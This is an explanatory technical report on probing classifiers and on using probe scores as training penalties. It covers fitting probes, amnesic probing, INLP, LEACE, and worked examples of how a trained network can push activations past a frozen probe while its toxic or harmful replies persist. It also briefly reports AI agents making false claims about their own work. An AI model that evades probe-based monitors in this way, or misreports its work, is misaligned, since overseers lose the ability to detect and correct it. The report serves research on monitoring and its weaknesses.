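# Probing classifiers as training penalties

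## What a probe is and where it can enter training

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts one property from the numbers a neural network computes internally. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the toxicity of a reply, or whether a statement is a lie. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached probes to many points of an image classifier, compared them to thermometers, and kept them from influencing the network. Most work with probes does the same. This report covers what happens when researchers instead use the probe's score in training to change the network.

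Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, written h. A language model computes one activation at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a modern model, h has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely means anything by itself.

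A linear probe boils h down to one number:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The offset b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as an estimated probability that the property is present. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. Some probes use a small nonlinear network instead of the weighted sum, but understanding the linear kind is enough to follow most of the experiments.

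### Fitting a probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give a typical recipe for building a probe, in this case a toxicity probe for Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google. They prompted the model with toxic comments from a public collection of online discussions, had it generate replies of up to 64 tokens, and recorded the activations at all 34 layers, averaged over the tokens of each reply. A separate text classifier then rated the toxicity of each reply. Replies rated 0.5 or more got the label y = 1, and the rest got y = 0.

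With 500 labelled examples in hand, they rescaled the entries of h to a common range and ran logistic regression, which looks for the w and b that make this quantity small on average:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is near zero when the probe gives a toxic reply a score close to 1, and it grows without limit as that score approaches 0. Minimizing the loss is easy because, as Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex and so has no inferior local minima.

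Suppose each activation has two numbers, invented here for illustration, and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A toxic reply with h = (1.5, 0.5) gives w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82. A harmless reply with h = (0.2, 0.9) gives −1.5, and a score of 0.18. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5. A second toxic reply, with h = (0.5, 1), gives −1, so its score is only 0.27 and its loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss is (p − y)h with respect to w and p − y with respect to b, or (−0.37, −0.73) and −0.73 for this reply. One full step against the slope gives w = (2.37, −0.27) and b = −0.27, which raises the reply's score to 0.66. The same step also raises the harmless reply's score from 0.18 to 0.49, which later steps have to correct. Logistic regression repeats this process over all the examples until the total loss stops falling.

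A probe should be judged on examples that were not used to fit it. When h has more entries than there are examples, some w will usually separate even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect score on the fitting data means very little. Wehner and Fritz fitted one probe per layer, kept the one at layer 20 because it did best on separate validation data, and used 50 held-out replies to choose the score above which a reply counts as toxic.

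### Measuring how good it is

A probe's error rates depend on the cut-off score above which it flags a reply. Suppose three unseen toxic replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags two of the three toxic replies, a true positive rate (TPR) of 67%, and one of the three harmless replies, a false positive rate (FPR) of 33%. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches the same two toxic replies, but raising it to 0.8 makes the probe miss a second toxic reply.

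AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well scores rank examples, without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. In the example, the toxic reply scores higher in eight of the nine toxic–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss most of its targets when few false alarms are allowed. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, recorded AI agents doing everyday office and shopping tasks, and fitted a probe to detect reports in which an agent made a false claim about its own work. The AUC was 0.979. But when the cut-off allowed false alarms on only 1% of innocent turns, the probe caught just 18.9% of the runs that contained a false report. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were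 only 37 such runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but detection rose steeply as the cut-off was loosened. Since false alarms take up somebody's time, developers tend to fix the FPR first and accept the resulting TPR. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, typically set the FPR between 0.01% and 10%.

Even a probe that does well on all of these measures shows only that the property can be decoded from h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the network uses the property.

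### How training changes a network

Training a network works much like fitting the probe above, but with millions or billions of weights. A loss measures how bad the current output is. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and each training step moves every weight slightly against its slope. To find the slopes for early layers, the software works backwards from the loss through every operation in between. Each of those operations must therefore be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in its input produces a proportionate change in its output.

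Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest case. It trains a pretrained language model to imitate a set of texts, using −log(probability of the text) as the loss. Each step makes those texts a bit more probable.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of an example to copy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that gets +1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature, the answer corresponds to the switch, and the reward is usually one score for the whole answer. Sampling words is not differentiable, so the gradient cannot pass from the score back through the text. The algorithm instead samples answers and makes the high-scoring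 ones more probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's scores.

The reward is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, so developers add a cost for straying too far from the starting point. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training then maximises the average of

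r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. The KL term is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the answers that π now produces. An answer that has become five times as probable contributes log 5, about 1.6, and at β = 0.1 that costs 0.16 units of reward. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

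Where does the reward come from? Often from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one. Preference learning assumes that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), fits a reward model to many such choices, and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻:

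loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

DPO's gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. DPO uses only answers that exist before training begins, whereas GRPO has the model generate new ones at every step.

### Four routes into training

The most direct way to use a probe is to add its score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma on toxic comments with

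total loss = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the probe counts. The probe is frozen, so w and b stay as they were. The gradient of the penalty runs back through w into h, and from there into the weights of the probed layer and the layers before it. The later layers receive a gradient from L_LM only, and the probe receives none.

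A second approach keeps training the probe, as an adversary to the model. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted an image classifier trained on labelled pictures from one source, such as synthetic images, to work on pictures from another, such as photographs. They trained a second classifier to tell the two sources apart from the activations, and trained the layers below it to make it fail. The second classifier learns from the gradient of its own prediction loss. The layers below receive that gradient multiplied by −λ, added to the gradient from the main task.

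The score can also go into a reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, replaced the reward R with R − λS, where S is a probe's score for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Their probe read activations from the reward model, not from the network that writes the answers. They then generated up to 32 answers per question and kept the one with the highest adjusted reward, so no weights changed. *hacktrace* (2026) instead subtracts a probe penalty from the reward during GRPO training on coding problems, to discourage cheating. GRPO updates the network's weights with the gradient of the sampled answers' probability, scaled by the reward. No gradient passes through the probe, so the update carries no direct information about which change in h would lower the score.

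In the last route, the probe's score only helps label the data before training starts. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma generate five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, marked the reply with the lowest probe score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected, and ran DPO on the pairs. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to simulate which of two answers, one truthful and one deceptive, a labeller would prefer, and trained on the resulting labels with DPO or GRPO. The preference method computes the gradient from those labels. No gradient reaches the probe or passes through it, so the probe affects the network only by influencing which answer is labelled as preferred.

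A developer can also refit the probe at intervals during training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists this as a variant of using the probe in the loss or the reward.

One reason to penalise a model's internals rather than just its bad outputs is that some properties hardly show in the output. A reader cannot tell from a confident false answer whether the model lacked the information or had it and answered wrongly anyway. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and notes that later layers can still produce a wrong answer. A penalty on internals might address such cases. It might also address cases where a model behaves well only because it registers that someone is watching, which are hard to detect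 from outputs alone.

The other reason is that running a probe adds almost nothing to the cost, because the network has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Those probes monitor a deployed model, but the saving carries over to training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own factual errors. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 using a large language model with web search as the judge. They still needed that judge to label the examples for fitting the probes.

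The worry about all four routes is Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

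## What a probe score shows about what a network uses

A probe's score can fail to reflect a network's behaviour even when nobody trains on the score. An accurate toxicity probe shows only that toxicity can be decoded from h. It does not show that the network's later layers rely on that information when they produce a reply (use), let alone that changing the information would change the replies in the intended way (control). A developer who adds the probe's score to a loss is relying on the probe for control.

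### Decoding without use

Some of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang measured how much in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task from the same words by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. Every occurrence of a word kept the same tag, so "cat" might be labelled a preposition throughout. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word.

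A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo sorts words by part of speech, since the same probe does nearly as well on random tags. ELMo can't be using the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang drew them after its training was over, yet even a linear probe recovers most of them.

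*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to control tasks on the grounds that a random tag depends only on which word it is, while a real tag can depend on context. A lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task for every word it had seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags drops substantially when the probe runs on a randomly initialised model, so accuracy on the control task reflects the activations as well as the probe. Both objections concern how much the probe and the activations each contribute to accuracy, and neither gives a reason to infer that a network uses information because a probe can decode it.

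Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that inference more directly by training networks on a task where a property could not help. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb in the 69,652 sentence pairs was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. A probe on one of the resulting networks could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, where chance was 50%. For a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the figure was 82.9%.

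Much of that information came from the word vectors the networks started with, and training did not remove it. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense for the same type of network was 61.4%, lower but still above chance. Large language models learn a great deal in pretraining, so a probe on one of them can easily find a property that is irrelevant to the task at hand.

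### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from a trained network's activations and measured how much worse the network became at its task. The network was BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. In the main experiment, BERT could also see the word itself, so its accuracy before the deletion was about 94%. The researchers edited the last layer's activations and passed them on to the component that predicts the word.

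They deleted each property with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP starts by fitting a linear probe. It then removes from every activation the part that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

After this step w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives everything the same score. But a new probe may still succeed. In the previous section's worked example, the probe had w = (2, −1). The step moves the first toxic reply from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1), leaves the second toxic reply at (0.5, 1), and moves the harmless reply from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.8). A new probe that uses only the second number, with a cut-off of 0.9, now classifies all three correctly, while the old probe classified only two correctly before the step.

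INLP therefore fits a new probe to the edited activations, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats the process. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of what always guessing the most common label would achieve. INLP removes directions faster for a property with many classes, because each round removes roughly one direction per class.

INLP removes only the information that linear probes can find. In *Null It Out*, 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

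Deleting hundreds of directions from a 768-number activation will damage almost any network, whatever those directions carry. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions and compared the damage. They also ran a selectivity control (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity), in which they attached the property's true label to each edited activation and retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the deletion also removed something else.

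All figures in this table are percentages, except the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | With true label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
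| Named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Coarse part of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb) is the clearest example of information that BERT uses. Removing it lowers word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while random removal lowers it only to 89.65%. In a second version, Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, and many of the changed predictions put a content word where a function word belongs, such as "rotate" for "and" or "say" for "of".

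Phrase ends are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the network does not use. The probe's accuracy is almost 25 points above guessing, yet deleting the information it decodes slightly raises word prediction accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.32%.

The result for dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role in its sentence, provides almost no evidence about whether the network uses them. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and accuracy fell to 7.05%. Removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy to 12.31%, so little of the fall can be attributed to grammar in particular. The selectivity control supports the same conclusion, because restoring the true labels brings accuracy back to only 73.78%.

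That control is easy to pass, though. Retraining the word-prediction step with extra label features adds three or four points even when no information has been removed, which is why several entries in the last column exceed 94%. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that a true label is useful enough that it may make up for the loss of unrelated information.

A finding that a network does not use a property also applies only to the layer and task tested. In the version that hid the word, as BERT's own training does, the effect of deleting information about phrase ends was small but no longer zero. Accuracy fell from 57.71% to 56.19%, while random removal lowered it to 57.27%.

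They also deleted coarse part-of-speech information from earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers with the words visible. When they deleted it from any of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt most of the deleted information, even though BERT's weights were frozen.

### Deleting as little as possible

INLP removes so much from the activations that its results are hard to interpret. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, and they derived the smallest edit that makes those means equal.

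Suppose first that all classes have the same mean activation. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at that class's mean activation, so every class has the same average score. The loss used to fit the probe is convex, so replacing each score with its class average cannot raise the average loss. The probe can therefore do no better than giving every input the same score.

Now suppose that the means differ. Let toxic replies have mean activation m₁, harmless ones m₀, and let q be the share of toxic replies. The best constant guess has w = 0 and p = q. The slope of the loss with respect to w, which was (p − y)h for one example, averages out to

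−q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if the two means coincide. Otherwise a small step in w towards m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a property with two classes, write d = m₁ − m₀, m for the overall mean, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of h vary together. The edit is

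h′ = h − [d·Σ⁻¹(h − m) / d·Σ⁻¹d] d

The bracket is a number that measures how far h leans towards the toxic class, and the formula subtracts d multiplied by that number. On average the bracket is larger by exactly 1 for toxic replies than for harmless ones, so changing h along this one direction is enough to shrink the gap between the class means from d to zero. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE reduced the dimension of the activations by 17. INLP reduced it by 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

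As He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the "no linear probe" guarantee covers only average convex loss on the data used to fit the eraser. It does not cover every score's AUC, new data or nonlinear probes. For example, suppose each activation is a single number, with toxic replies at 1, 1, 1 and −3 and harmless ones at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are zero, so logistic regression fits a weight of zero and gives every reply the same score. Yet a cut-off at zero classifies six of the eight correctly, and a nonlinear rule can classify all eight.

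LEACE's guarantee also does not cover subgroups. He and colleagues applied LEACE to activations from chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, but tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

Later layers can rebuild what an earlier deletion removed, so Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed. Deleting part-of-speech information throughout LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information than a probe's accuracy could be.

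### The BERT experiment with cleaner tools

Mean projection, a simpler relative of LEACE, removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of everything else. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single such projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as many rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the word vectors less.

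Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, then repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods on three of the six properties. Word prediction again started at 94.12%:

| What they removed | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
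| As many random directions | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| As many random directions | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| As many random directions | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

Two of the three INLP results fail the random-direction control, because removing random directions did more harm than removing dependency labels or fine part of speech. The 2020 result for fine part of speech had seemed reliable but did not reproduce. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to randomness in INLP, which removed 765 directions in their run and 585 in the original.

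Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, and removing the same number of random directions had little effect. Restoring the true labels returned accuracy to 96.5–97% in every case. So BERT seems to use dependency labels, which the original experiment could not establish.

Removing coarse part of speech causes a 32-point fall with INLP, but the fall is only about 7 points with the cleaner methods' mean projection and 4 with LEACE. INLP probably overstated how much BERT relies on this property. The smaller figures might be too low, since mean projection and LEACE leave nonlinear traces of the property behind. They also come from single runs on one model. Any of the three methods can delete features that merely correlate with the property.

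### From use to control

A frozen linear probe in a loss term has one direction, so the most similar deletion removes only that direction. Such a deletion is a poor test of whether a network uses the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether the bits seen so far contain an odd number of ones. On that task and one other, deleting a single probe direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%, which would suggest that they barely used the information.

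But a new probe on the edited activations was as accurate as before, because the activations had held several copies of the information and the deletion had removed one. When Jiang used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, nine of the ten combinations of model and task lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions reduced their above-chance accuracy by at most 4%.

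Deleting one direction can also change a model's behaviour without improving it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A truth probe on the model separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Deleting the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model did use the information.

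To see which part of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They picked 16 features that were both prominent in the probe's weights and influential on the answer. Deleting these flipped 12.1% of answers. Deleting the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped only 6.1%, although it changed the probe's score more than three times as much. Deleting random features flipped under 1%.

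This means that some changes to h lower a probe's score a lot but alter behaviour only a little, which is a problem for anyone planning a penalty. In a sample of 800 statements, deleting the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features had pushed the model towards saying "true", so without them it said "false" more often, whether or not the statement was true. The model used the features, but deleting them gave no control over its honesty.

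Swapping a property's value comes closer to testing whether the property controls a network's output than deleting the property does. For example, in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", one can edit BERT's activation to encode a plural subject and check whether the prediction changes from "locks" to "lock". In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separate probes to measure how fully such edits changed the target property and how well they preserved a second one. Every method involved a tradeoff between the two, but swaps were far more reliable than deletions.

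### Deletion after training and a penalty during training

All of these experiments keep the weights θ fixed and compare the network's output from h with its output from an edited h′. Training with a penalty instead changes the weights to minimise the penalised loss, so both the layers that compute h and the layers that use it can change.

This is why Elazar and colleagues decided against using adversarial training to delete properties. It would have retrained the network they wanted to study. Canby and colleagues also distinguish whether a model already uses a property from whether further training could make it do so.

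Retraining even one linear layer can restore much of the bias that deleting a concept removed. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to delete gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, from which a linear classifier predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the typical difference between women and men in the classifier's true positive rate. The deletion cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. This restored about two-thirds of the lost bias, although gender was still hidden from linear probes overall. A likely reason, which He and colleagues describe, is that women and men can have the same mean activations overall but different means within each profession.

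A deletion experiment supports a conclusion about one trained network. If performance falls well below the random-direction control, the network was relying on something that the deletion removed, at that layer and for that task. This does not show that a network must have that information to do the task. BERT may rely on part of speech because it was the easiest thing to learn, and a BERT trained without it might have learned to do the task another way.

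If a network trained with a probe penalty does its main task as well as before, and new probes of several kinds can no longer find the targeted property, then the task can be learned without that property in any form those probes can detect. This doesn't show whether the original network used the property. If the main task gets worse instead, the property may be necessary, but λ may also have been too high or the training too short.

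The most important case for safety is when a network has a low probe score but its replies are as toxic as ever. The original network may never have used the probe's direction, so the penalty could lower the score without affecting toxicity. Alternatively, the original network may have used the direction, and training led it to produce toxic replies another way. Examining only the penalised network isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Deleting the direction from the original network helps, because if the replies stay just as toxic, that network did not depend on the direction.

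If the deletion makes the replies less toxic, the penalty is more likely to work, but it still might not, because the deletion was tested on weights that training will change. Belrose and colleagues raise the same problem for LEACE. They suggest building such deletions into training, but leave open whether the network would then store the property in a nonlinear form that the deletions miss.

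## Differentiating the loss through a frozen probe

When a developer adds a frozen probe's score to the loss, the network trains on

L = L_task + λ · σ(w·h + b)

Write z for the logit w·h + b, and p for the score σ(z). The slope of σ at z is p(1 − p), and the slope of z with respect to h is w. By the chain rule, the penalty's gradient with respect to the activation is

λ · p(1 − p) · w

In this expression, w is the only vector and the rest is a single number, so the penalty pushes h directly against w for every input. If h has 1,000 entries, the penalty puts no pressure on the 999 dimensions perpendicular to w. Training can only move h by changing weights, and a weight change that lowers the score may also move h along those dimensions, but that movement doesn't affect the penalty.

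The gradient scales with p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the logit z is 0, drops to 0.105 at z = 2, and is about 0.0025 at z = 6. A reply that the probe scores at 0.998 therefore gets one hundredth of the gradient that a borderline reply gets, so the replies the probe is surest about receive almost no correction.

Penalising the logit z instead of the probability gives the gradient λw, which doesn't fade. But it doesn't stop either. Since z has no lower bound, training can keep reducing the loss by pushing down the logits of replies that are already harmless. Two other penalties avoid both problems. The first is −log(1 − p), the cross-entropy loss for the label "harmless". The second is the hinge max(0, 1 + z), which is zero once the logit is below −1. The table gives the size of the push for each penalty, as a multiple of λw:

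| Penalty | z = −6 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.0025 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0025 |
| Logit z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.0025 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| max(0, 1 + z) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared the last two using continually updated probes and found little difference between the resulting models. None of these choices changes the direction in which the penalty pushes the activations.

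### How the score can fall while the behaviour stays

Suppose h has two coordinates. Toxic inputs give h = (1, 1) and harmless ones give h = (−1, −1), so either coordinate alone separates them. The later layers produce a toxic reply whenever the coordinates sum to more than zero. The probe reads only the first coordinate, with w = (2, 0) and b = 0.

For a toxic input, z = 2 and p = 0.88, and the penalty's gradient is (0.21λ, 0). The penalty therefore acts only on the first coordinate, and training can end with toxic inputs at (−3, 1) and harmless ones at (−3, −1). The probe now gives both a score of 0.0025, and the first coordinate no longer carries any information about toxicity. The second coordinate still does, and a retrained probe with w = (0, 2) scores the two inputs at 0.88 and 0.12. If the later layers switch to writing a toxic reply whenever the second coordinate is positive, the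 replies are the same as before. The penalty's gradient never reaches those layers, and if the training text is toxic, the switch lowers L_task.

The model can satisfy the penalty even more simply by subtracting 4 from the first coordinate of every activation, which puts toxic inputs at (−3, 1) and harmless ones at (−5, −1). Their logits are then −6 and −10, so the probe flags neither. The probe still ranks toxic inputs above harmless ones, so its AUC stays at 1, and a lower cut-off would separate them again. The later layers only have to move their own threshold from 0 to −4.

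Real activations have many more than two coordinates. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to Gemma-3-1B, each on a different 500 examples, and the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was 0.25. If two vectors with that similarity have the same length, a step against one lowers the other's logit by only a quarter as much. Some of the difference between the vectors is probably noise from small samples, but Jiang also found, in deletion experiments, several copies of the same information in one activation.

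### A frozen penalty on harmful replies

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers tested whether this happens in practice. They started with two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. They trained each model for up to 50 steps. At each step, the model answered harmful and harmless prompts, a frozen linear probe scored every token of the answers, and the researchers added the hinge penalty to the loss. The only other loss term was a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

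The probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness, which a separate language model rated from 0 to 1 on 100 test prompts, stayed above 0.40. On 40 further prompts, harmfulness fell from 0.76 to 0.53 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.61 for Mistral, so the penalty had some effect, but far less than one would expect from the probe's scores. Using 16 frozen nonlinear probes at once did no better, with harmfulness at 0.63 for Llama and 0.67 for Mistral. Harmfulness fell much further when the researchers kept updating the probes during training.

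They also plotted the activations. Within a few steps, those for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together in the direction opposite to w, far enough that the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. The two groups remained separable, and new linear probes reached AUCs of 0.90 on Llama and 0.88 on Mistral, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 before training. This is the uniform shift from the example. The penalty covered answers to both harmful and harmless prompts, so it did not discourage moving both groups.

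A penalty on differences would discourage it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, wanted language models to forget passages they had memorised. They paired each memorised passage with a paraphrase and penalised

(w·[h_memorised − h_paraphrase])²

with w scaled to length 1. A shift common to both passages cancels out. They refitted w every 25 steps, so their probe was not frozen, but a frozen one would have the same two weaknesses. Driving this penalty to zero removes the average difference along w and guarantees nothing about other directions. Training can also overshoot and reverse the difference. A probe fitted to other passages then gets almost every label wrong on a new one, and its accuracy falls below chance. An auditor might take that for successful erasure, although inverting the probe's answers would make it accurate again. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting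 whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy.

A penalty on one direction disturbs the rest of the network less. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, one such penalty suppressed 6.6 times as much recall per unit of lost capability as the best of four penalties on the whole difference between the activations.

### Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz tested both a penalty from a frozen probe and preference labels generated by probes on Gemma-3-1B. They used a version without alignment training because the aligned one rarely produced toxic replies. They prompted the model with toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset and applied the probes to layer 20.

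In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma on 10,000 toxic comments, with and without the penalty λp. A developer might want the penalty when a dataset contains useful information in offensive language. In the second, they ran DPO on pairs of Gemma's own replies, using either a probe or a text classifier to pick the less toxic reply in each pair. They then used the text classifier to count toxic replies to 100 new prompts. Before training, the share of toxic replies was 0.22 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second.

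| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
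| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty's apparent benefit in fine-tuning is three replies out of 100, a drop from 0.38 to 0.35. A share of 0.35 measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or 0.048. The standard error of the difference between two such shares is about 0.068, more than twice the drop. A 95% interval runs from a reduction of 0.16 to an increase of 0.10. This interval treats the two sets of replies as independent, and since the prompts were the same, the true error may be somewhat smaller. But the interval also leaves out the variation between training runs, and Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single seed. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning without the penalty gave 0.40 instead of 0.38, a difference two-thirds as large as the apparent benefit.

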